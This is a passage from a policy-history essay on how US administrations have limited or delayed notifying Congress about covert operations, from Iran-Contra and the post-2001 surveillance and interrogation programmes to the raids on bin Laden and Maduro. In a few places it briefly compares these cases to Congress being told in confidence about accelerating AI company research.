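The Justice Department set out the legal defence six weeks after the sales were exposed, in *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986), written by Charles Cooper. Cooper began with the president's executive power under the Constitution, which he took to cover nearly all dealings with foreign countries, especially secret negotiations and intelligence work. He cited a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations.

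Cooper then turned to the risk to life. In 1860 a judge had thrown out a lawsuit against a naval commander who bombarded a Nicaraguan town on the president's orders after attacks on Americans there. Cooper reasoned that if presidents could use force on their own authority to protect Americans abroad, Reagan could surely use the milder means of diplomacy and a limited arms sale.

Cooper's last step was to apply the rule that when a law is vague and a strict reading might be unconstitutional, lawyers prefer the reading that avoids the problem. He concluded that notice was timely if it came as soon as the president judged that telling the committees would not interfere with the operation's success. This left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell them.

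The risk to life is a better argument for the operation than for hiding it from Congress, because telling Congress does not mean asking its permission. The 1936 case also concerned an arms embargo that Congress had authorised, so critics regard the Court's broader remarks as side comments. Cooper disagreed with these critics, but admitted in a footnote that there was "room for some dispute" about a delay of several months, and that time pressure had prevented a full analysis of both sides.

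Cooper's standard also has a practical flaw, because an operation that keeps failing never reaches the point when the president must report it. AI acceleration would be an even harder case, since a company's research has no natural end.

Officials later tried to narrow the opinion. Rostow (1989), in *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action*, summarised a draft letter by William Barr, who then held Cooper's old post. Barr argued that the opinion covered only extraordinary circumstances, such as risks to human life, and only until they ended. One of the hostages, the journalist Terry Anderson, remained captive until December 1991, so even on Barr's reading the White House could have withheld notice for almost six years.

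In 1991 congressional negotiators wrote that "timely" notice meant "within a few days". According to the Congressional Research Service, President George H. W. Bush said he expected to meet that standard but reserved a constitutional right to take longer. The two branches have never settled the disagreement.

### How long Carter waited in 1980

Reagan's defenders had a precedent in the hostage crisis of 1980, when Jimmy Carter kept two operations in Iran from Congress. One got Americans out of the country who had avoided capture at the embassy in Tehran and were hiding in Canadian diplomats' homes. In the other, a military force set out to rescue the hostages but turned back after helicopters broke down. Most members of the intelligence committees accepted being told about both only afterwards. The law then could require reports to as many as eight committees, so early notice was riskier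 for Carter than for Reagan.

The law professor John Norton Moore pointed out that Carter's administration had spent months planning the rescue without telling Congress, so its silence was short only when counted from the operations themselves. A more important difference is that each of Carter's operations had a clear end, after which the committees heard about it, while each disappointment in the arms sales led to another shipment and another reason to delay telling Congress.

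Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director under Carter, had drawn a similar distinction before the Senate in 1980. He said advance notice could be a problem when lives were in danger or speed was essential, but Congress should generally hear about long-running activities at the start. Cooper replied that Turner had not considered operations that were both long and dangerous, and that a stricter rule for long ones would push presidents towards military force instead of diplomacy. This is a reasonable worry about telling full committees, but a less convincing reason for not telling eight people.

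### Oliver North and the *Achille Lauro*

At the congressional hearings in July 1987, North justified deceiving Congress by claiming that its members leaked. He gave two examples. The first was about the American attack on Libya in 1986, and the second was about the *Achille Lauro*, an Italian cruise ship that Palestinian gunmen hijacked in October 1985. The hijackers killed an American passenger and later left Egypt on an airliner, which US Navy fighters forced to land in Sicily. North testified that revelations by "a number of members of Congress" had "very seriously compromised our intelligence activities".

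*Newsweek* answered that the details in its cover story on the interception had come from "none other than Colonel North himself". The Constantine Institute's *Who Leaked Achille Lauro Operation Details* (2008) includes a *New York Times* report of the exchange, and the White House's *News Summary* (1987) for 20 July also carried the accusation.

The cover story, *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (1985), fits *Newsweek*'s account. It quotes private conversations in which North proposed the plan to Poindexter by asking, "Do you remember Yamamoto?" Yamamoto was a Japanese admiral whose plane American fighters shot down in the Second World War. The quotation almost certainly came, directly or at second hand, from North or Poindexter. The magazine also reported that a broken scrambler on the president's plane had forced Reagan to discuss the operation on an open line, and that an amateur radio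 operator had listened in.

If *Newsweek* was right, North was blaming Congress for leaks about an operation that he had leaked himself. Its reply doesn't clear Congress completely, because members may have said harmful things elsewhere and the reply doesn't cover Libya.

### The Republican minority's case for secrecy

Eight Republicans on the investigating committees, including Cheney and Broomfield, agreed in their *Minority Report* that not telling Congress about the sales for almost a year had been excessive. They thought that Casey and Poindexter had overreacted to a real problem, and that leaks from the executive branch were as serious as leaks from Congress.

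Their examples came mostly from press accounts and books, and they warned that some might be untrue. Clement Zablocki, a senior House Democrat, had reportedly told *Newsweek* about a secret plan to topple Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Senator Joseph Biden had reportedly threatened twice to disclose covert plans that were "harebrained". On 3 November 1985, shortly before the antiaircraft missiles went to Iran, the *Washington Post* revealed another plan against Gaddafi, and Casey complained to Reagan about leaks from both branches.

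Cheney and colleagues also argued that Reagan had not told even the congressional leaders because some senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had themselves come under suspicion of leaking. That is a reason to worry about one or two of the eight, but hardly a reason to exclude the Speaker of the House and everyone else.

The minority's best evidence came from the investigation itself. All 26 committee members and about 165 staff had access to its secrets, and newspapers soon reported closed testimony by a former CIA station chief. The committees let only three staff lawyers hear Poindexter's first testimony about the Contra money, and it did not leak. This is a good argument for telling few people, but not for keeping Congress uninformed, since those three lawyers worked for Congress. The minority proposed a single, smaller intelligence committee instead of ending notice altogether.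 The Tower Commission, a board that Reagan had appointed to review the affair, had suggested a similar body modelled on the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

### Whether eight leaders would have stopped the sales

The Tower Commission accepted that secrecy was defensible before the first shipment, because officials expected the hostages to be released soon afterward. But it concluded that the administration should have told Congress once that shipment failed to free them all. Consulting Congress might have shown Reagan how the public would react and might have influenced the decision to continue.

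Whether briefing the eight congressional leaders would have changed the policy is conjecture. An honest briefing in January 1986 would have had to explain that 504 antitank missiles had secured the release of one hostage. But Reagan had already heard strong objections from inside the government. In June 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had called a draft of the new Iran policy "almost too absurd to comment on". The secretary of state, George Shultz, also opposed the sales. Objections from the eight might have made no difference, and some of them might have approved, since few politicians would have wanted to be blamed if a hostage died after they had blocked a deal.

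The congressional leaders had some advantages over the cabinet. Reagan could not dismiss them, half of them were Democrats, and they could press the committees to cut the CIA's money. They could also have threatened to make the sales public, which the White House feared and which was probably their strongest means of stopping the sales. They might also have warned Reagan that he could lose voters' support. After the sales were exposed, the number of Americans who approved of his performance fell by 30 percent. The journalist Lou Cannon called it "a costly triumph" that the administration had hidden the sales for so long.

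The most likely effect of telling the eight congressional leaders would have been to end the sales sooner, perhaps after McFarlane returned from Tehran in May 1986 without the hostages. Telling them probably would not have prevented the first direct sale. The diversion of money to the Contras might still have stayed hidden, since Poindexter testified that he concealed it even from Reagan. A leader who asked what Iran had paid and where the money had gone might have uncovered the diversion, but only if the officials answering had told the truth.

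The majority on the investigating committees recommended that presidents report every covert action within 48 hours, with no exceptions. The minority called this unconstitutional and unwise. Both sides agreed that the failures of people, rather than of laws, were the underlying cause of the affair. Hamilton, who went on to chair the House investigation, later regretted believing McFarlane in 1985, but doubted there had been much choice when officials were so willing to lie.

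## Surveillance and interrogation after 2001: notice limited to a few leaders

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush's administration began two secret programmes and told a few congressional leaders about each, whereas Reagan had told nobody in Congress about the Iran arms sales. The NSA intercepted some Americans' international communications without court orders. The CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and interrogated them with methods that included waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Both programmes ran for years before most legislators were officially told about them, and both led to bitter arguments over what the leaders had known and whether they had agreed.

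### Who heard about the surveillance, and when

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires intelligence agencies to get an order from a special court before most wiretapping inside the United States. On 4 October 2001 Bush authorised the NSA to intercept calls and emails into and out of the country without such an order if one party seemed to belong to al-Qaeda or an allied group. Under the same authorisation, the NSA also collected phone and internet records in bulk, which show who contacted whom but not what they said. Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days.

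Most of what the public knows about the briefings comes from the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five departments and agencies. White House officials and Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, first briefed members of Congress on 25 October 2001. They briefed the Gang of Four, then made up of Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi from the House and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate. The Senate passed the Patriot Act, which loosened several of FISA's limits, on the same day. Nearly every senator voted without knowing that the president had already authorised surveillance outside FISA.

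Hayden had been more open about a smaller expansion. On 2 October he told the House Intelligence Committee that he was expanding operations under his existing powers, according to a longer classified report by the same Offices of Inspectors General (2009), since released. Two days later Bush signed the far broader order, after which Hayden needed White House approval for each member he briefed. The *NSA IG Report*, a 2009 draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General leaked by Edward Snowden, records that Hayden pressed for permission. He told Vice President Dick Cheney he was sure the order was lawful but worried about the politics.

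The NSA gave about 49 briefings to members and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007. Only 17 took place in the four years before the press revealed the programme, and the other 32 or so came in the thirteen months afterwards. Emptywheel's *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008), a left-leaning blog's analysis of an official list, shows that only three legislators besides past and present members of the Gang of Eight were briefed before the press revealed the programme. Two of them, Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, were the senior members of the Senate subcommittee that handled defence spending. In total, about fifteen members of Congress were briefed in those four years.

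By January 2007 the NSA had cleared 3,033 people to know about the programme. Sixty of them worked in Congress, and most of these probably learned of it only after newspapers had reported it. Any risk of a leak from fifteen legislators was small compared with the risk from the thousands of officials who also knew.

### Jay Rockefeller's handwritten letter

Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003 but did not hear about the surveillance until 17 July. Leaders could not take notes, and Talking Points Memo reported that Rockefeller could not discuss the briefing with his staff or other senators, even those on his committee.

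That day Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand "to reiterate my concerns" (quoted in UPI, 2005). He said the programme raised "profound oversight issues". He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not fully evaluate the programme without staff or counsel, much less endorse it. The briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data. John Poindexter, who had hidden the Contra money from Congress in 1986, was running it. That month the Senate was voting to cut off the project's funds, and Rockefeller could not tell his colleagues that the NSA was already collecting records in bulk.

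Rockefeller put a copy of his letter to Cheney in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. The journalist James Risen, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, found no evidence that Cheney replied. The NSA answered some questions from Rockefeller and other members, according to a draft report by the agency's inspector general. Those questions and answers are not public.

Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, three days after the story broke. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, responded scornfully that senators have "significant tools" for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools", in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005). Cheney later called Rockefeller's letter "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning that Rockefeller had written it to protect himself (The Hill, *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection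 A ‘CYA’*).

Cheney had a point about the sealed copy, since its main use was to prove later that Rockefeller had objected. But the rules left Rockefeller few other options. He could complain only to officials who had already decided to go ahead, and he had no way to find out whether his worries were justified.

### The White House meeting of 10 March 2004

The White House was almost as strict with its own lawyers. Until May 2003 John Yoo was the only lawyer working on the programme in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows. His superior there did not know the programme existed. When Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith took over the work, they found that Yoo had misdescribed some of the NSA's activities in his memos and ignored a section of FISA about wartime. By March 2004 they and James Comey, the acting attorney general, had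 concluded that some of the activities had no legal basis. Bush's order was due to expire on 11 March.

On 10 March Bush told Cheney to call in the congressional leaders and explain the impasse. The whole Gang of Eight met Cheney, Hayden and other officials that afternoon in the White House Situation Room. Emptywheel found no other briefing before the disclosure that all eight attended together. The White House invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the leaders learned of the department's objections from people who rejected them.

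Those present disagree about what the leaders said. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, wrote down some individual concerns but testified in 2007 that the consensus was to continue the programme, at least for the time being. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate's Democratic leader, denied there had been a consensus. Pelosi's spokesman said she had objected and sided with Comey, though she didn't dispute that most of those present wanted the programme to continue. The inspectors general did not interview the eight leaders, and no transcript is public.

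Even the subject of the meeting was later disputed. Gonzales testified that the Justice Department's objections concerned "other intelligence activities", not the wiretapping that Bush had by then acknowledged. But The New York Sun's *Documents Show Briefing Focused on Surveillance Program* reported that an official memo from May 2006 listed the meeting as a briefing on the wiretapping. The confusion probably arose because a single presidential order covered several activities. A leader who supported "the programme" at the meeting may have meant only some of them.

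That evening Gonzales and the White House chief of staff went to a hospital to ask John Ashcroft, the seriously ill attorney general, to approve the renewal. Ashcroft refused, and Bush renewed the order the next day without the department's approval. Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, drafted resignation letters. Mueller also complained that keeping the department out of the congressional briefing looked like an "end run" around Comey. On 17 March Bush agreed to stop the activities that the department couldn't defend, which included the bulk collection of internet records. The NSA resumed that collection in July under an order from the surveillance court.

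The programme changed because officials who knew its details threatened to resign. The eight leaders had one afternoon to give their views, and they had heard only one side's account.

### How the programme reached *The New York Times*

*The New York Times* revealed the wiretapping on 16 December 2005. The newspaper said it had delayed publication for a year after hearing the administration's concerns, and had left out some details that officials thought terrorists could use. Its reporters therefore knew about the programme in 2004, before nearly all members of Congress did.

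The reporters cited nearly a dozen unnamed current and former officials. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, told *Newsweek* in 2008 that he had been one of them. He had worked in the office that prepared applications to the surveillance court. According to the longer inspectors general's report, only the head of that office officially knew about the programme until March 2004. He had to ask his lawyers to rewrite applications without telling them why, and told them they need not sign anything that made them uncomfortable.

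Tamm says he approached a former colleague on the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee before he called the newspaper, without success. This fits Pozen's suspicion that insiders who can't take an objection to a committee take it to the press. It is only one case, and Tamm might have called the newspaper anyway. Nobody has publicly tied the story to any of the legislators who knew, but most of the reporters' sources remain unidentified.

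### What Congress did once the full committees knew

The White House waited another five months to brief both full intelligence committees, on 17 May 2006. Fox News' *Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director* reports that the White House had feared leaks from a larger group. It agreed to the briefings because Bush had nominated Hayden to run the CIA, and without them only seven of the Senate committee's 15 members would have questioned him with full knowledge of the programme. Roberts, who had mocked Rockefeller for feigning helplessness, now argued that his committee could not do its constitutional duty unless every member knew about the programme, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given*.

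Members left the briefings with mixed views of the programme. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congressional Reaction to NSA Briefing* quotes Bud Cramer, an Alabama Democrat on the House committee, as saying afterwards that "my direction of thinking was changed tremendously". He said the programme might be valuable, but he still didn't know whether it was legal. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, was still worried about privacy.

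Some supporters of the surveillance objected to the secrecy, and even a committee chairman whom the White House trusted could not be sure that he had been told about everything. Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chairman of the House committee, had known about the programme since 2004 and backed it. *Ally Warned Bush on Keeping Spying From Congress* (Lichtblau and Shane, 2006) reported that in May 2006 he sent Bush a sharp letter, warning that the administration might have broken the law by hiding other intelligence programmes from Congress.

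The surveillance court and Congress then gradually gave the surveillance a firmer legal basis. One of the phone companies, nervous after the newspaper story, preferred a court order to a presidential request, and the court issued one in May 2006. In January 2007 the court also took over authorising the wiretapping, but its procedures were so slow that the number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 to 3,000. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a lasting one in July 2008. The second law let the NSA target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each, protected the companies from lawsuits, and required the inspectors general to investigate the original programme.

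So most members voted to allow much of what the White House had hidden from them. If Congress would also have agreed in 2001, as defenders can argue, the president had less reason not to ask, and asking could have spared the NSA several years of legal doubt.

### Whom the CIA told about its interrogations

The CIA treated its detention and interrogation programme as a covert action, so the law allowed the president to limit notice to the Gang of Eight. In practice the agency usually briefed only the four leaders of the intelligence committees.

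In August 2002, CIA interrogators waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner they took for a senior figure in al-Qaeda, at least 83 times. The agency briefed Goss and Pelosi on 4 September and Graham and Shelby on 27 September, after it had used the method. In February 2003, it briefed Roberts and Jane Harman, a California Democrat who had just replaced Pelosi on the House committee.

Harman wrote to the CIA's general counsel within days. She asked whether the president had approved the methods. The agency had told her it planned to destroy its videotapes of Abu Zubaydah, and she urged it not to. The general counsel's reply did not answer her question about the president. The CIA destroyed the tapes in November 2005. Like Rockefeller, Harman had objected in writing and could do little more. She could not tell the rest of her committee that the tapes existed, so the committee could not demand them.

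The other members of the intelligence committees learned about the interrogations officially in September 2006. Hayden, by then the CIA's director, briefed the full Senate committee on the 6th, the day Bush acknowledged the secret prisons in a speech. Of the 119 prisoners known to have passed through the programme, 117 had already entered CIA custody. In 2005, after press reports of abuse, Congress had banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners anywhere in the world, but most members voted without an official account of what the CIA was doing.

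Once more members were informed, Congress went further and passed a bill limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the army's field manual. The House approved it in December 2007 and the Senate two months later, but Bush vetoed it. Barack Obama imposed the same limit by executive order in January 2009, and Congress made it law in 2015. After learning of the two programmes, Congress therefore approved most of the surveillance but banned most of the interrogation methods.

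### What Pelosi heard in September 2002

In 2009, after Obama published the legal memos behind the interrogations, Republicans asked why Pelosi, by then the Speaker, had not objected when she was briefed in 2002. Pelosi answered that the briefers had told her waterboarding was legal but that the CIA was not using it. She accused the CIA of misleading Congress.

According to the CIA's own list of briefings, the September meeting covered the methods interrogators had used on Abu Zubaydah. Leon Panetta, Obama's first CIA director, told the agency's staff that its records showed the briefers had been truthful. But when he sent the list to Congress, he cautioned that it was based on memos and officials' recollections, and that the committee would have to judge its accuracy. Goss, who attended the meeting with Pelosi, wrote that the leaders had understood what the CIA was doing and had supported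 it.

Part of the list was wrong. Graham said the CIA told him it had briefed him on four dates. He checked the notebooks in which he recorded his daily activities, found that three of the briefings had not taken place, and said that the agency then conceded the point. He did not remember hearing about waterboarding at the fourth.

Pelosi's position has a weakness too. She acknowledged that an aide who attended the February 2003 briefing had told her about the waterboarding, and that she had left it to Harman to protest. She may have remembered events in her own favor. Nobody can settle the matter, because there is no shared transcript and the only written record belongs to the agency whose honesty is in question.

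### The Senate study of 2014 and the CIA's reply

In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its staff's study of the programme, which drew on more than six million pages of CIA records. The committee found that the CIA had given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department about how harsh the interrogations were and how much useful intelligence they produced. It also found that the agency had avoided or impeded congressional oversight. In 2002, for example, the CIA did not answer Graham's requests for more information, and its officers noted among themselves that he would soon leave the committee.

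The CIA had written its reply in 2013 and published it alongside the study. The agency admitted that it had been unprepared to run prisons and had failed to hold some officers to account. It accepted that Hayden's testimony to the committee in April 2007 contained errors. But it denied setting out to mislead anyone, and maintained that the interrogations had produced intelligence that helped stop attacks and save lives. The committee's Republican minority dissented, and complained that the staff had interviewed none of the officers involved. The majority answered that a criminal investigation had made interviews impractical.

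Whether the CIA lied or made honest mistakes matters less for judging the briefings than for judging its officers, since a leader can't act well on a false account in either case. Briefing the full committee in 2006 didn't solve the problem. The study found many inaccuracies in the later briefings too. The committee could check what the CIA said only when its staff had the agency's documents and several years to read them. So merely extending an oral briefing from two members to fifteen may not be much of an improvement.

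### How a leader's silence becomes consent

The same difficulties arose in both programmes. A leader hears one account from the officials who run the programme and can't check it against documents. Judging it takes technical or legal knowledge that few legislators have, and the rules forbid asking anyone who has it. A leader who still has doubts can't share them with colleagues, so no committee can hold a hearing or vote. The leader can protest only to the executive, which can ignore the protest. Later the executive can point out that the leader attended the briefing and did not stop the programme.

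The private companies the NSA asked for help had more freedom than the senators. Rockefeller, whose job was to oversee the agency, could not consult a lawyer. One internet company brought an independent lawyer to its meeting with the NSA and eventually decided not to take part. Another company asked for a written opinion from the attorney general and received a letter assuring it that the request was lawful. A third company's chief lawyer declined the request.

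The executive used the leaders' supposed consent to make decisions as well as to defend them afterwards. On 11 March 2004 Hayden had to decide whether to continue the surveillance without the attorney general's approval. He later told the NSA's inspector general that he went ahead because the members of Congress he had briefed the day before supported the programme, because it was valuable, and because his own lawyers considered it legal. Some participants remember that briefing as a disagreement, but it helped to keep the programme running through a legal crisis.

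According to the Senate study, CIA director Michael Hayden told a group of foreign ambassadors that every member of the Senate Intelligence Committee had been fully briefed and that the interrogations were "America's program", although several senators had written to him to object. In 2007 a Justice Department lawyer relied on the CIA's assurance that no member of Congress had privately called for the programme to stop or thought its methods inappropriate, but the study found that Senator John McCain had told the CIA that waterboarding and sleep deprivation were torture.

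A leader told in confidence that an AI company's research was running at twice its old pace would face some of the same difficulties. METR needed eleven weeks with Anthropic's records to reach its estimate, and a leader under the rules that bound Rockefeller could not ask METR, or anyone else, whether the figure he or she had been given was sound. If the leader said nothing, an official could later say that Congress had been informed and was satisfied.

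### What defenders of the briefings answer

Hayden has always maintained that the briefings were serious. He told the inspectors general that they lasted as long as members had questions, and that nobody ever suggested the NSA should stop. After the 2009 report, he said he had wanted members to understand that the programme was "bigger than a bread box", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Hayden says Congress informed of surveillance program*. Rockefeller's letter to Cheney expressed concern but did not ask him to stop the programme. One argument is that if a senator had firmly told the vice president to end it, the White House would at least have had to weigh the risk of a fight.

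The leaders could also have tried to cut the programme's funding. The NSA spent about $146 million on it between the 2002 and 2006 fiscal years, from extra funds for counterterrorism, and Inouye and Stevens sat on the subcommittee that approved such spending. But they could hardly have cut a secret item without explaining why to colleagues who were not allowed to know what the money was for. Albert Engel could threaten to raise the atomic bomb project on the House floor in 1945 because he had not been sworn to secrecy, whereas the leaders after 2001 had already agreed to keep the secret.

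Some leaders approved of what they heard, although critics sometimes write as if every briefed member were a silenced opponent. Goss supported the CIA's methods and said so, and many voters in 2002 would have agreed with him. Roberts and Hoekstra backed the surveillance, and even Pelosi accepted that in March 2004 most of the eight wanted it to continue. But as Sagar described, for years voters could not tell which leaders approved and which felt powerless.

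Defenders add that the legal dispute would have arisen whatever Congress knew. Yoo argued in his memos that Congress could not restrict the president's power to gather intelligence against an attack. A president who accepted that advice might have carried on despite the full committees' objections, as Bush did for a few days despite those of his own Justice Department. That seems right about the first months after the attacks, when few members would have wanted to obstruct him, but it is less convincing about the later years. The legal theory was weak enough that two lawyers exposed its flaws within months of reading it, and the inspectors general blamed the delay in finding them on the White House's refusal to let more lawyers see it. The intelligence committees had their own lawyers, who could have read the same memos in 2002.

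## Military raids and strikes, 2011 to 2026: secrecy before a fast operation

The surveillance and interrogation programmes ran for years, so officials had time to tell more members of Congress about them. A raid lasts a few hours, and if the target hears of it beforehand, the target may escape and the raiders may die. The argument from speed and surprise should therefore be most convincing for raids and air strikes. Before four such operations between 2011 and 2026, what American administrations told Congress ranged from months of briefings for some legislators to nothing.

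### Who knew about Osama bin Laden's compound

In August 2010 the CIA followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and began to suspect that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living there. According to Time's *How It Went Down*, President Barack Obama let only five other people at the White House know until December. When the CIA turned to the armed forces for help with a raid, the White House let two senior officers in on the secret. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, and Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, still did not know.

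But some legislators knew about bin Laden's compound before the raid. *US Rolled Dice in bin Laden Raid* (Gorman and Entous, 2011) reports that Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, called a secret meeting with lawmakers in December 2010 to get tens of millions of dollars to watch it. As with the atomic bomb in 1944, the executive told Congress because it needed money. Panetta had not asked the White House first, and Tom Donilon, the national security adviser, was "astonished" to find out six weeks later.

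Mike Rogers, the Republican who took over the House Intelligence Committee in January 2011, learned of Osama bin Laden's compound that month. Fox News' *Top Lawmakers Kept in the Loop on UBL from Day One* reported that Rogers and his staff director had many briefings after that, and so did Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, had known for some time, and Carl Levin, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, also knew. It isn't clear whether any of them knew the date of the raid, but a warning about the compound alone would have let bin Laden escape.

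Four administration lawyers worked on the raid in such secrecy that they could not consult their own aides. They concluded that the covert action law allowed the president to delay notifying Congress until after the raid, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Before bin Laden Raid, Obama Administration's Secret Legal Deliberations* (2015). They then discovered that Panetta had already briefed several senior members. The attorney general, Eric Holder, heard about the raid only the day before.

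Panetta handled the secret roughly as he had told the Senate he would during his confirmation. According to the Congressional Research Service, he wrote then that if a disclosure could lead to deaths, it might be prudent to tell only the leaders of the two intelligence committees.

### What leaked before and after the raid

Obama gave the order on the morning of Friday 29 April 2011, and the raid took place on Sunday 1 May after bad weather delayed it by a day. Panetta had met the lawmakers almost five months earlier, so the short time between the order and the raid was no obstacle to telling them.

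By then several hundred people in the government knew about the raid, and none of them leaked it, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by The Yeshiva World. If the number was 300 and everyone was equally likely to talk, telling eight legislators as well would have raised the risk of a leak by less than 3 percent. If each legislator were ten times as likely to talk as a soldier or planner, the risk would have risen by about a quarter. That increase would be worth worrying about when a leak could kill helicopter crews, but the legislators who did know about the raid kept quiet.

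A leak of the executive's own files came closest to ruining the raid. On 25 April *The New York Times* reported on classified military documents that WikiLeaks had published. One mentioned both Abbottabad and bin Laden's courier. *Time* points out that if bin Laden's protectors had read it closely, the commandos might have found an empty house.

CNN broke the news of bin Laden's death five minutes after officials telephoned members of Congress. The timing suggests that a member or an aide talked, although officials were making hundreds of calls at home and abroad. The helicopters had already left Pakistani airspace, so whoever talked spoiled the president's announcement but endangered nobody. The executive branch's own disclosures were much worse. Gates recalled that senior officials agreed that night to release no operational details, but that the agreement "fell apart" the next day. Zenko,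 in *Osama Bin Laden's Death*, attributes this partly to unnamed government sources willing to leak.

### Who heard about the strikes on Iran in June 2025

On 21 June 2025 American bombers attacked three Iranian nuclear sites. Just over a week earlier, before Israel began striking Iran, the Trump administration had briefed the Republican leaders of both chambers, Mike Johnson and John Thune, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Axios' *Trump administration briefed lawmakers before Israeli strikes* (2025) noted that such briefings also help a president guard against second-guessing by Congress if things go wrong.

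Before the American attack on Iran, the administration notified members of Congress mostly along party lines. It told all four Republicans in the Gang of Eight in advance, but not Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, according to Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025).

Accounts conflict on when the other two Democrats were told. Axios reported that Schumer got a cursory call beforehand, while NDTV's *Top Democrats Not Briefed Before US Strikes On Iranian Nuclear Sites* cites a Politico report that he and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, were told only after the bombing. The White House said it had tried but failed to reach Jeffries in time. Jeffries complained that he had received only a "courtesy call" and that the administration had ignored his request for a proper Gang of Eight briefing.

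Secrecy mattered, because a warning could have helped Iran shoot at the bombers or move nuclear material. But the bombers took about 18 hours to fly from Missouri, which left time for a few more phone calls, and the administration had already accepted the risk of telling some legislators. Leaving out Warner and Himes removed only two people from the list, and they were the two best placed to ask hard questions about the intelligence. Congress designed the Gang of Eight to include both parties. A defender could argue that a president's opponents have the strongest motive to leak, but that reasoning would exclude them from every secret.

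### The leaked damage assessment

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, suggested they had been less successful, and it leaked to the press within days. Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak* (2025) reported that the White House called the assessment incomplete, declared "a war on leakers" and planned to limit the classified information it shared with Congress. The FBI opened an investigation into the leak.

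The case for blaming Congress for the leak depended on timing. Officials had posted the assessment on Monday night to CAPNET, a secure system that legislators use to read classified material. A senior White House official told CNN that the administration believed the leak had followed soon afterwards, according to Shafaq News' *Trump to limit Congress access after Iran strike report leak* (2025). Johnson went further and accused Democrats of offering classified documents for others to view. But Good Morning America noted that the administration had not publicly named CAPNET as the source.

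No public evidence has shown that the leak came from Congress, and the FBI does not appear to have announced a result. The timing proves little, because the people who wrote and approved the assessment had it before any legislator did and could have leaked it on the same day.

A later case shows that at least one insider was talking to reporters at about that time. In October 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, a senior planner on the Pentagon's Joint Staff. According to an internal report described in *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026), Sylvia had admitted giving classified information to two journalists. The leaks began as early as June 2025, and he once read from notes on a secret document to a reporter in a Virginia diner. Caputo and Novelly do not connect Sylvia with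 the DIA assessment, so the case doesn't rule out Congress as the source of that leak.

The assessment leaked after the bombers had returned, so the leak is weak evidence of whether eight people can keep a secret before an attack. It embarrassed the president and may have shown Iran what American intelligence could see of the damage, which is a reason to guard such documents. But Congress needed this one to judge whether the attack had worked. On 24 June, the day after officials posted it, the administration called off a briefing for the whole House, and Jeffries (2025), in *Leader Jeffries Statement on Trump Administration Canceling Congressional Briefing on Iran*, asked what facts the administration was trying to hide. Both chambers got their briefings later that week.

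### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas after a cyberattack and limited bombing. Nobody in Congress had advance notice. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, began calling members only once the operation was under way or over, and briefed the Gang of Eight two days later. Trump explained that "Congress has a tendency to leak", as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

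Rubio explained more carefully that the raid was "trigger-based", meaning that several conditions had to be right on the same night, and officials watched for them night after night. In remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he said officials could hardly phone members to warn them of a raid that might or might not happen within 15 days. At a Senate hearing later that month, the Democrat Chris Coons pointed out that the forces had rehearsed for months. Rubio answered that rehearsals only test whether a plan is feasible, and that Trump did not have a real choice until late December, when negotiations with Maduro had failed.

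This explains why the administration could not have given a date in November, but not why it could not have told the eight leaders in the last week of December that a raid was possible. Panetta had briefed legislators about Abbottabad when some analysts thought there was only a 60 percent chance that bin Laden was there, and before anyone had chosen a plan. Rubio's point about the wait was stronger. Eight people scattered around the country for the holidays would have had to keep the secret for an uncertain number of nights, and a careless remark on any of them could have prompted Maduro to move.

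Rubio testified that a contractor for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, leaked the plan to capture Maduro beforehand, according to Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was 'trigger-based operation'*. He said that publication would have endangered lives or probably forced the government to cancel the mission. If he is right, the leak was a real danger, and it came from the executive's side after the administration had withheld the plan from Congress.

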